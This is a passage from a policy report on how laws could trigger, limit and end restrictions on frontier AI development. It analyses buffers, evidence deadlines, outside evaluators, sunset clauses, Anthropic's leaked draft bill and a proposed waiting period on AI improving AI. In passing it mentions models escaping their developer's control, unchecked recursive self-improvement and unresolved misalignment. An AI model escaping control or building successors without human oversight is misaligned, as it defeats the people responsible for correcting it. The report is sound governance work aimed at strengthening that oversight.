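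"Retreat" describes 2025 fairly well, but not the whole period since 2023. The federal government added a reporting rule, removed it, imposed sudden restrictions and then withdrew those too. States have moved more slowly and only towards more regulation, although the federal government is trying to reverse that. By December 2026 a large developer had somewhat more duties than in early 2023, and state laws had restored much of what Trump removed when he revoked Biden's order.

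The summer's restrictions are weak evidence about how long a serious pause would last. If half of all such restrictions became permanent, two independent ones would still both end a quarter of the time. These two weren't independent, because the same officials imposed both within two weeks. That administration wanted the industry to grow, and rich companies were pressing it to relent. The restrictions also applied to the release of finished models. A halt in training, written into law after a disaster, would have different supporters and be much harder to withdraw by letter.

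For the deferral critique, what the government responded to matters more than how quickly it acted. It restricted Fable 5 three days after release because of a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, revealed little new danger. When AI agents attacked a real company, its main response was an unenforceable agreement. A conditional strategy needs nearly the opposite, with stronger responses to greater dangers.

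## Design features meant to prevent delay

A trigger may never be met, it may be met but not recognised, or it may be recognised but ignored. Each failure needs a different fix. Setting the trigger earlier, for instance, gives everyone more time but doesn't stop a company from ignoring it.

### Earlier triggers

A buffer triggers the warning before the danger begins, so that developers have time to respond. They usually measure it in capability or computing power, but responding takes a certain number of months, and the same buffer provides fewer months when progress is faster.

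Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for a sixfold increase in effective compute between the warning level and the danger point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a ninefold increase in a year as an example of ordinary progress and an 81-fold increase as an example of a doubled pace. A sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months at the first rate and less than five at the second. Gaps between tests shorten it further. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model just short of the warning level would not trigger the warning, and by the next test it could be only a 1.5-fold increase from the danger point. That leaves about two months at the ordinary pace and one at the doubled pace.

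It makes more sense to set the buffer by how long the response takes. If securing a model's weights takes eight months, the buffer has to cover a little over a fourfold increase at the ordinary pace and about a nineteenfold increase at twice that pace.

A nineteenfold buffer would catch many harmless models, and false alarms are disruptive when the response is a halt. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards. A false alarm would then mean some extra monitoring. Anthropic dropped its own numerical buffer in 2024 because nobody could measure it with confidence, so there is little evidence that such buffers work in practice.

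### A deadline for ambiguous evidence

A buffer doesn't help if the tests never give a clear answer. One solution is a rule that treats the trigger as met unless the developer can rule out the danger by a set date. Suppose a model shows a warning sign and the developer has 60 days to show that the risk is low. If it can't, the safeguards apply as though the tests had found the danger. The deadline gives the developer a reason to start the trial early and recruit enough people, because a slow trial no longer lets it carry on without the safeguards.

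Anthropic followed a similar default, without a fixed date, when it added its biological safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI did the same when it tightened security around Astra in August 2026. Neither company waited for proof, which is the best evidence that such a rule can work.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) is a set of proposals for governments. One option would let an agency penalise a developer that hadn't completed the required evaluations, or whose outside evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. A developer would then gain nothing by delaying the evaluator.

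The difficulty is deciding how much proof to require. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's August risk report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, so a rule requiring certainty would have stopped the company at once, which amounts to acting now. The default suits measures that a company can tolerate if the alarm turns out to be false. For a response as severe as a pause, a law could tighten in steps, such as more monitoring after 60 days and limits on internal use after 120.

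### Legal authority before the emergency

Even an undisputed finding is of little use to a government that must still pass a law before it can act on it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and many of its rules were due to apply two years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

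If a legislature grants the power in advance, lawmakers can settle the slow debate before an emergency, and an agency can then act within weeks. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that officials will probably try to slow AI down at some point whether or not anyone has prepared. If nobody works out the mechanisms now, he expects them to use a flawed one. More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies also called for preparation in the summer of 2026, signing an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*.

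The export controls on Fable 5 show both the speed and the danger of using an existing power. The Commerce Department could restrict the model three days after its release because it already had the power to do so, but Congress had not designed that power for judging AI models. Critics quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) objected to the escalating government intervention even though they had little sympathy for Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

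Anthropic lists ways to limit an agency's power to impose restrictions. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. It might have to go to court for a remedy. In an emergency, it could impose a restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

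These limits can also bring back the delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) described a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. If testers can't tell whether a model's risk is low or high, the government will rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei has since admitted mistakes over the draft, but the article lists only presenting the text as a finished bill and overriding too much state law.

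### Work that starts at once

A company is more likely to obey a trigger if it would lose less by obeying. In the earlier example of a broken promise, a company would lose 30 units by pausing and 10 by breaking its word, so it carried on. If security work done beforehand had cut both the length of the pause and the resulting loss by three quarters, the company would have lost only 7.5 units by pausing and would have had a reason to keep its promise.

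Anthropic proposes duties for large developers that would apply before anyone has found a danger. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, maintain a security programme, publish risk reports at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to start engaging an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The duties would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small laboratories would be exempt, and the largest companies already do much of what the proposal requires.

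Voluntary preparation can fall behind schedule. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic moved the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May to September so that staff could work on more basic improvements. Those had a target date of July 2027, but the company thought its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A legal duty would at least have forced it to explain that gap to a regulator.

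More recently, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It's hard to know how much this effort would shorten a future pause.

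### The regulatory ladder

Anthropic uses the term "regulatory ladder" for duties that grow with the danger. In its Roadmap, it set a target of 1 July 2026 for publishing such proposals. The lowest rung is transparency and basic oversight, which Anthropic considers right for today's models. Higher rungs involve tougher outside testing, stronger incident reporting and deeper government oversight. At the top, regulation might resemble that of nuclear energy or finance.

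The Advanced AI Framework, released in June, appears to be the promised set of proposals. It covers the lower and middle rungs in detail. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the rules cover. Policymakers could begin with light enforcement and revisit that choice as models improve.

A ladder makes each increase in regulation smaller and so easier to accept. But the framework doesn't specify which capability would trigger each step, so each one would need a new political decision, which is another chance to delay. In June, Anthropic offered policymakers a range of options for blocking the deployment of unsafe models. By the end of November, after a summer of incidents, its chief executive wanted governments to be able to block training as well, although the company had not met any published condition for taking that step.

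### An independent judge

A developer that judges its own models has a strong reason to find that they haven't met a trigger. Anthropic accepts that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Hiring an outside evaluator isn't sufficient if the developer can choose a lenient one. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 70 percent chance of spotting a real danger, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could quietly try all five and publish the most favourable review would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one who missed the danger. With one evaluator assigned at random, the chance of a miss is 30 percent. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones in high-stakes cases. It also suggests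 paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making them wait before they take jobs at AI companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require each leading company to host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already begun working with some such evaluators. They could notice what a company leaves out of its reports, which matters because METR learned most from evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. Their access increases the risk of leaks, and Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

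Bank supervision is the model for these evaluators, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). It's a mixed precedent, because the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Independent evaluators can help people recognise that a trigger has been met, but someone still has to act on the finding.

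### Honest reports without automatic penalties

Karnofsky argued for dropping automatic consequences on the grounds that people describe a risk more candidly when doing so won't halt their own company. The objection is that a company can then admit to a serious danger and carry on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous.

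Aviation regulation offers a possible model for encouraging people to disclose safety problems while keeping the power to stop unsafe activity. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report, but it can still ground an aircraft. The comparison has limits, since one pilot's report rarely threatens an airline's whole business, while a finding about a frontier model might threaten the developer's.

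For AI, this would mean penalising a developer for hiding evidence while leaving the decision about a pause to someone else. Anthropic's framework does only part of this. It would punish misleading statements, but one listed ground for blocking further models is a finding of significant catastrophic risk, which may come from the developer's own assessment. A company that honestly reports such a risk could therefore have its further models blocked. Using only the outside evaluator's finding would reduce the pressure to hide risks, although the evaluator would still depend on the company for much of the evidence.

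### Europe's longstop dates

Another way to prevent endless waiting is a longstop date, a fixed date on which a rule takes effect even if its trigger has not been met. The European Union considered one for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. These rules cover stand-alone AI used in areas such as employment, education and border control, and AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies were waiting for overdue technical standards on how to comply.

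In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules should start after it had confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready and companies had then had time to adapt. This trigger did not depend on evidence of danger, but it raised the same problem, because a slow committee could have postponed the rules indefinitely. The Commission therefore added longstop dates, when the rules would start even without its confirmation.

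| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 September 2026 that the tools were ready, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 March 2027. If it hadn't confirmed this by June 2027, the rules would have started on the longstop date.

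Legislators kept the longstop dates and removed the trigger, which left what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a fixed timeline. The main attraction was certainty, since companies can't easily plan audits and contracts when officials might start the countdown at any time, and six months is short notice for redesigning a product. Fixed dates also remove a reason to obstruct the standards, because late standards no longer postpone the rules. Data Protection Report (2026) adds that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish, and that companies following the published standards will be presumed to comply.

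Compared with the original law, people subject to these systems lost 16 months of protection in the first category and a year in the second. The EU also gave up the chance to start earlier if the standards arrived quickly. The standards could still be late, which would give companies the same grounds to ask for another postponement. But the amendment also added new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

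August 2026 had also been a fixed date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before it, which the law firm Garrigues described as the very last minute. A longstop date therefore holds only if the legislature leaves it alone. But it does require those who want a delay to act. In this case they had to get a new law passed in about eight months, and the rules would have applied if they had failed. Under a trigger without a longstop date, they could have waited.

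A law on frontier AI could use the same design by requiring stronger security when a model reaches a stated capability or on 1 January 2028, whichever comes first. The requirement would then take effect by that date even if the capability trigger was badly chosen or the tests were unclear. The deadline would also apply if alignment turned out to be easy, so it suits safeguards that are worth having anyway. Adding such a deadline to a pause would turn a conditional strategy into a decision to pause by that date whatever the evidence showed.

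### A speed limit on AI improving AI

A government can also impose a mild limit from the start, without first establishing that AI is dangerous. Amodei made the best-known proposal of this kind in his second essay, published on 30 November 2026. He wants a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and thresholds that block more capable models lacking matching safety measures.

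The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by using AI to write code that filters training data. Amodei fears the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after the development of a significantly more capable frontier model. During that time, nobody could use the new model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

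According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei has started a 14-day version inside Anthropic as an experiment, exempting safety and security research. The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It said no incident caused the training delay.

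A waiting period delays research by much less than its full length because staff keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would have doubled the pace, the company loses 30. The limit therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but it slows research more when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is the situation Amodei fears.

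Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day version by 37 days. Lifland gets broadly similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days in his model, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both papers use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The delays they estimate are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

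Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days per model generation would delay the point of no return by only 84 days. This generously assumes that six more generations remain before that point and that no progress happens during the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone. The cost of the 14-day wait seems small. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to other things.

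Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how hard alignment is. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He still finds the waiting period promising and recommends making it longer.

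A wait can also produce evidence. METR needed eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a similar study would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. With the longer wait, outsiders could examine a model before it helped build the next one, and a regulator would have evidence to use when deciding whether to extend the wait.

To apply the limit, somebody still has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could train a series of slightly better models that each fall below the threshold. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. After the first essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A law with an outside agency would answer that objection, but the 14-day experiment doesn't, because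 Anthropic decides which models count and can end it at any time.

For heavier restrictions, Amodei returns to a conditional strategy. His fifth principle would let a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this rule to a cap on computing power for capabilities research because the rule rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can measure computing power, while a judgement about whether safety has kept up would depend on the same ambiguous evidence as earlier triggers.

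The speed limit has a similar weakness when the agency wants to extend it. A legislature could impose the first 60 days without any proof of danger, but the agency would need a reason to extend them, and companies would dispute that reason. Amodei's outline lets the agency lengthen the wait at its discretion and doesn't describe what evidence would shorten it.

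## Design features that end restrictions, and where they conflict with prompt action

An agency that can extend a restriction at its own discretion, as under Amodei's plan, may keep doing so out of fear of blame. A law can counter this by ending the restriction unless someone renews it, or by stating in advance which findings require officials to lift it.

### How a law can end a restriction

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. If legislators can't agree, the restriction lapses instead of staying in force as an ordinary one would. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that short-lived laws suit new and poorly understood risks, because legislators have to return to the question when they know more.

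An exit criterion names the evidence on which officials must lift a restriction, whereas an expiry date applies regardless of what anyone has learned. For a model that might help a novice build a biological weapon, the criterion could be that outside testers spend 500 hours attacking the safeguards without getting usable advice. The law should also provide for lifting the restriction if the alarm proves false, or if changes outside the model, such as tighter controls on DNA synthesis, reduce the risk enough. Above all, the criterion must be achievable. If a developer had to prove that its model has no hidden goals, the restriction could last for decades, as Matthew Barnett warned.

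England's way out of its last Covid-19 lockdown is a rare case of written exit criteria that worked. In February 2021 the government published four tests, covering the vaccine rollout, the vaccines' effect on serious illness, pressure on hospitals and the threat from new variants. It planned to lift restrictions in four steps, at least five weeks apart, and to apply the tests before each one. When the Delta variant spread, ministers postponed the last step from 21 June to 19 July, and took it on that date. The tests had no numerical thresholds, which left ministers a lot of discretion. Ministers were under intense pressure to reopen, and officials under less pressure might have kept finding that the tests weren't met.

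The burden of proof matters as much as the expiry date. If an agency can renew a restriction by repeating its original reasons, the restriction can continue indefinitely. A stricter law would put the burden on whoever wants renewal and require evidence gathered since the last decision.

Limiting a restriction to named capabilities keeps it from spreading to models that lack them. A computing-power threshold lacks this advantage because it covers more developers as chips get cheaper. The usual remedy is scheduled revision. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, that would set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations and let officials adjust it by rule. Officials could use that power to widen or narrow the law, so a critic who fears permanent restriction would probably want a fixed date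 for each review and a duty to justify leaving the threshold unchanged.

Finally, a court can overrule an agency that has restricted a developer without good reason, but it has to do so quickly. By the time German judges found the closure of the Biblis nuclear plant unlawful, parliament had made it permanent.

### How often expiring laws get renewed

In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general sunset law, under which agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. About 35 states copied it within a few years. By 1990 roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws, according to Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990).

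Texas kept its law, which is one of the more thorough versions. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own staff, reviews most agencies about once every 12 years against criteria set in law. Roughly four in five agencies have survived. The state abolished fewer than one in ten outright and moved the work of most of the others that closed to another agency. Some of the closed agencies were very minor, such as the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest. The high renewal rate is consistent with meaningful review, because some work, such as licensing doctors, is still needed, and the legislature often changed how an agency worked when it renewed it.

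Congress used the same device in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of the law's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two brief extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. By 2011 it had extended those two, along with a related power from 2004, several times with no real change.

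The 2015 deadline was different because it came two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the provisions to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An independent oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A few weeks before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Its supporters couldn't wait for the controversy to pass, because the power would lapse if they did. Congress ended the bulk collection and renewed the rest. All three remaining powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and the president couldn't agree on terms.

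The Covid-19 emergency measures have a similarly mixed record. The American health secretary declared a public health emergency in January 2020. Each declaration lasted 90 days, but renewing it needed only the secretary's signature, and successive secretaries kept the emergency in force until May 2023 by renewing it 13 times. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Members voted to keep its temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. They had to accept or reject the powers as a whole, which made rejection unattractive during a pandemic. Even so, most of the powers expired on schedule in March 2022, and ministers had dropped some earlier.

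The weakest kind of expiry is probably the one for American national emergencies, which end after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

Renewal was usually routine when the people who held a power could extend it themselves, or when legislators had to vote on everything at once. An expiry date led to real review when independent staff had studied the question, or when outsiders had new evidence and the deadline gave them leverage. Unlike the Iran emergency, a restriction on AI would also have rich opponents with a strong motive to examine the government's case. These examples are mostly well-known ones, and surveillance powers and state agencies differ from a halt in training, so an 80 or 90 percent renewal rate shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

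Sunset clauses may also reduce delay. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel, in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), found that bills in one Congress were more likely to pass if they included one, presumably because opponents give up less when a law is temporary. An AI law with an expiry date might therefore pass sooner. Temporary laws can also serve opponents of regulation. A House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

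### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill contains several of these protections against a lasting restriction, and the reaction to it showed how much they can conflict with prompt action.

The 37-page draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks for some of the penalties. It would have made the Commerce Department the regulator, with outside evaluators assessing the largest developers' models every 180 days. It would also have let one federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

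Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case itself, and no other agency could suspend a model. These limits give critics who fear permanent restrictions almost everything they could ask for.

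Safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the draft would probably make an order to block a model harder to get than it is under existing law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

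Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to hold licences. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Developers would like that certainty, but a law that only Congress can update is a poor fit for models that change this fast. Anthropic has had to revise its own thresholds almost every year.

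Hashim grants that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on company security and on handling models that escape containment or automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the main idea. He said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, much as they already can over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, but that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws.

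Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that with catastrophic risks the government has to block the model first and argue afterwards. He also argues that Cimino's own comparison, American workplace safety law, supports this view, because it lets a court issue a temporary order against an imminent danger before hearing from the employer. The order lasts at most five days, so the employer gets a prompt hearing. Court review therefore needn't cause delay, provided the judge can act on limited evidence at first and ask for more later.

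The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Ambiguous tests can rarely prove that a danger is imminent, and some dangers become irreversible long before they become imminent. If thieves steal a model's weights in June and somebody uses them in an attack the following spring, the time to act was before June.

Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, because in June the government had cut off its main product on weak evidence and without asking a judge. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, and would rather the government have a formal power that developers could quickly challenge in court than the improvised one it used. It isn't clear that the draft would have prevented a repeat. Its bar on suspensions by other agencies sounds broad, but Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls, which officials used against Fable 5.

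Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, goes much further the other way. It would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That would be faster than going to court, but developers would depend on the judgement of a few political appointees.

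### Where ending a restriction leaves people unprotected

An expiry date ends a restriction whether or not the danger has passed. In July 2023 an American programme that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to guard against terrorism was due to expire. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme lapsed, although hardly anyone in Congress had concluded that the sites were safe, and federal inspectors could no longer enforce the security standards.

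Deadlines also give bargaining power to people who want something else. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held back a bill to extend several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, as leverage for unrelated measures. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open. A restriction on AI could easily lapse during a budget dispute.

Short terms make it more likely that a restriction will lapse while the danger remains. Suppose a danger requires four years of restriction, and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of succeeding. Six-month terms require seven renewals, so the restriction has about a 70 percent chance of lasting the full four years. One-year terms require only three, which raises the chance to about 86 percent. The real odds are probably better, since a government that has renewed twice is likely to do so again. But with one-year terms, a restriction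 imposed on a false alarm also lasts longer, unless somebody meets an exit criterion first.

When a default treats ambiguity as danger, each false alarm it causes gives people another reason to oppose renewal. If the first three restrictions turn out to have been needless, a legislature may well let the fourth one lapse.

Raising the government's standard of proof would reduce false alarms but bring back delay. In the formula for expected loss given earlier in the report, *q* is the chance that a restriction comes in time in a hard world, and *s* is the chance of a needless one in an easy world. Suppose a cautious court keeps *s* down to 0.02 but also blocks the government in most real emergencies, so that *q* is 0.3. With a 10 percent chance of a hard world, a loss of 200 from an unprevented disaster and a loss of 10 from a restriction, the conditional strategy has an expected loss of about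 14.5. That is worse than an immediate pause, which has a loss of 10.

### One rule, four cases

The features conflict less if each applies at a different stage. For example, a rule could put the burden of proof on the developer at first and on the government at renewal.

Under this rule, large developers have a permanent duty to test their models, report incidents and give outside evaluators access. If a test shows warning signs of a named capability and the developer can't rule out the danger within 60 days, an agency imposes a six-month restriction. During that time, the developer may not train a more capable model or give more people access to the existing one. The developer can challenge the restriction in court immediately, and a judge decides within 30 days whether the agency had reasonable grounds, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. It ends early if the developer meets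 a written exit criterion. Otherwise it lapses after six months unless the agency produces fresh evidence that the danger is real. Any time during which the developer refuses evaluators access doesn't count toward the six months.

Suppose an alarm about a model turns out to be correct. In January the model does well on tests of planning laboratory work, and by March its developer still can't show that the risk is low. The restriction begins, and evaluators start a trial with novices. In August they find that novices who use the model succeed four times as often as those who don't. The agency renews the restriction in September, and it lasts until outside testers fail to get past the new safeguards. The restriction helps the trial by preventing the developer from training a stronger model that would make the results obsolete, though rivals that aren't under the same restriction could still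 train one.

**A false alarm.** The warning is the same, but in April evaluators find that several older models already on sale give novices just as much help, and that none of this help is enough to build a weapon. This meets an exit criterion, so the restriction ends after about seven weeks. The second finding is needed so that a developer can't go ahead merely because its competitors' models are equally dangerous. Anthropic rejected that justification in 2023 and accepted it a year later.

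If the model turns out to be dangerous in a way that nobody had named, as happened with Mythos Preview's hacking ability under Anthropic's policy, the restriction never begins. Under the permanent duties, evaluators inside the company may still notice the problem, or an incident report may reveal it. A yearly review could then add the new capability to the list, but none of this helps if the first incident is the catastrophe.

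In an ambiguous case, the trial suggests after six months that the model doubles a novice's chance of success, but the margin of error is so wide that the model might make no difference. The agency has no fresh evidence that the danger is real, so the restriction lapses. The testing duties continue, and a stronger model can trigger a new restriction.

Deferral critics will dislike the ambiguous case most, because the restriction ends while the doubt remains. But if doubt alone justified renewal, the restriction could last as long as the doubt. A compromise would allow one renewal on doubt alone, for a total of one year. Ratchet critics can also object that if every new model produces another ambiguous warning, a developer could spend much of its time under successive six-month restrictions, even though each one is temporary.

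### What the combined rule would cost

Treating ambiguity as danger makes needless restrictions fairly common, so this estimate sets *s* at 0.3, with *q* at 0.8. The expected loss is then 7.5, compared with 10 for acting now. Of that 7.5, 4 comes from missed or mishandled dangers, 2.7 from needless restrictions, and 0.8 from justified restrictions.

If restrictions sometimes expire when they are still needed, *q* might fall to 0.7. The expected loss would then rise to 9.4, nearly eliminating the advantage over acting now. That advantage is gone once *q* drops below about 0.67. If *q* starts at 0.8 and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success, *q* falls to about 0.69 after three renewals and to 0.65, below the threshold, after four.

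| Version of the rule | *q* | *s* | Loss from a restriction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rule, with every needed renewal succeeding | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Combined rule, with some needed restrictions expiring | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 9.4 |
| No expiry, and restrictions persist | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30 | 14.5 |
| Government must prove an imminent catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.02 | 10 | 14.5 |

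On these numbers, the expiry date is still worthwhile if restrictions would otherwise persist and cause three times the loss. The combined rule would remain the better of the two until *q* fell to about 0.43, although imposing a restriction now that could later be lifted would be better than both well before *q* fell that far. The figures also slightly overstate the loss with an expiry date, because they count a six-month false alarm as equal to a long restriction. If the loss from a needless restriction is 5 because it ends quickly, the second row falls from 9.4 to about 8.

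The result depends on how large the catastrophe would be. If the loss from an unprevented catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 200, the expected loss is 33.4 under the combined rule with *q* at 0.7, and 30.5 under a restriction that persists but keeps *q* at 0.8. Someone therefore has reason to insist on the expiry date if they expect the smaller catastrophe, but to give it up if they expect the larger one.
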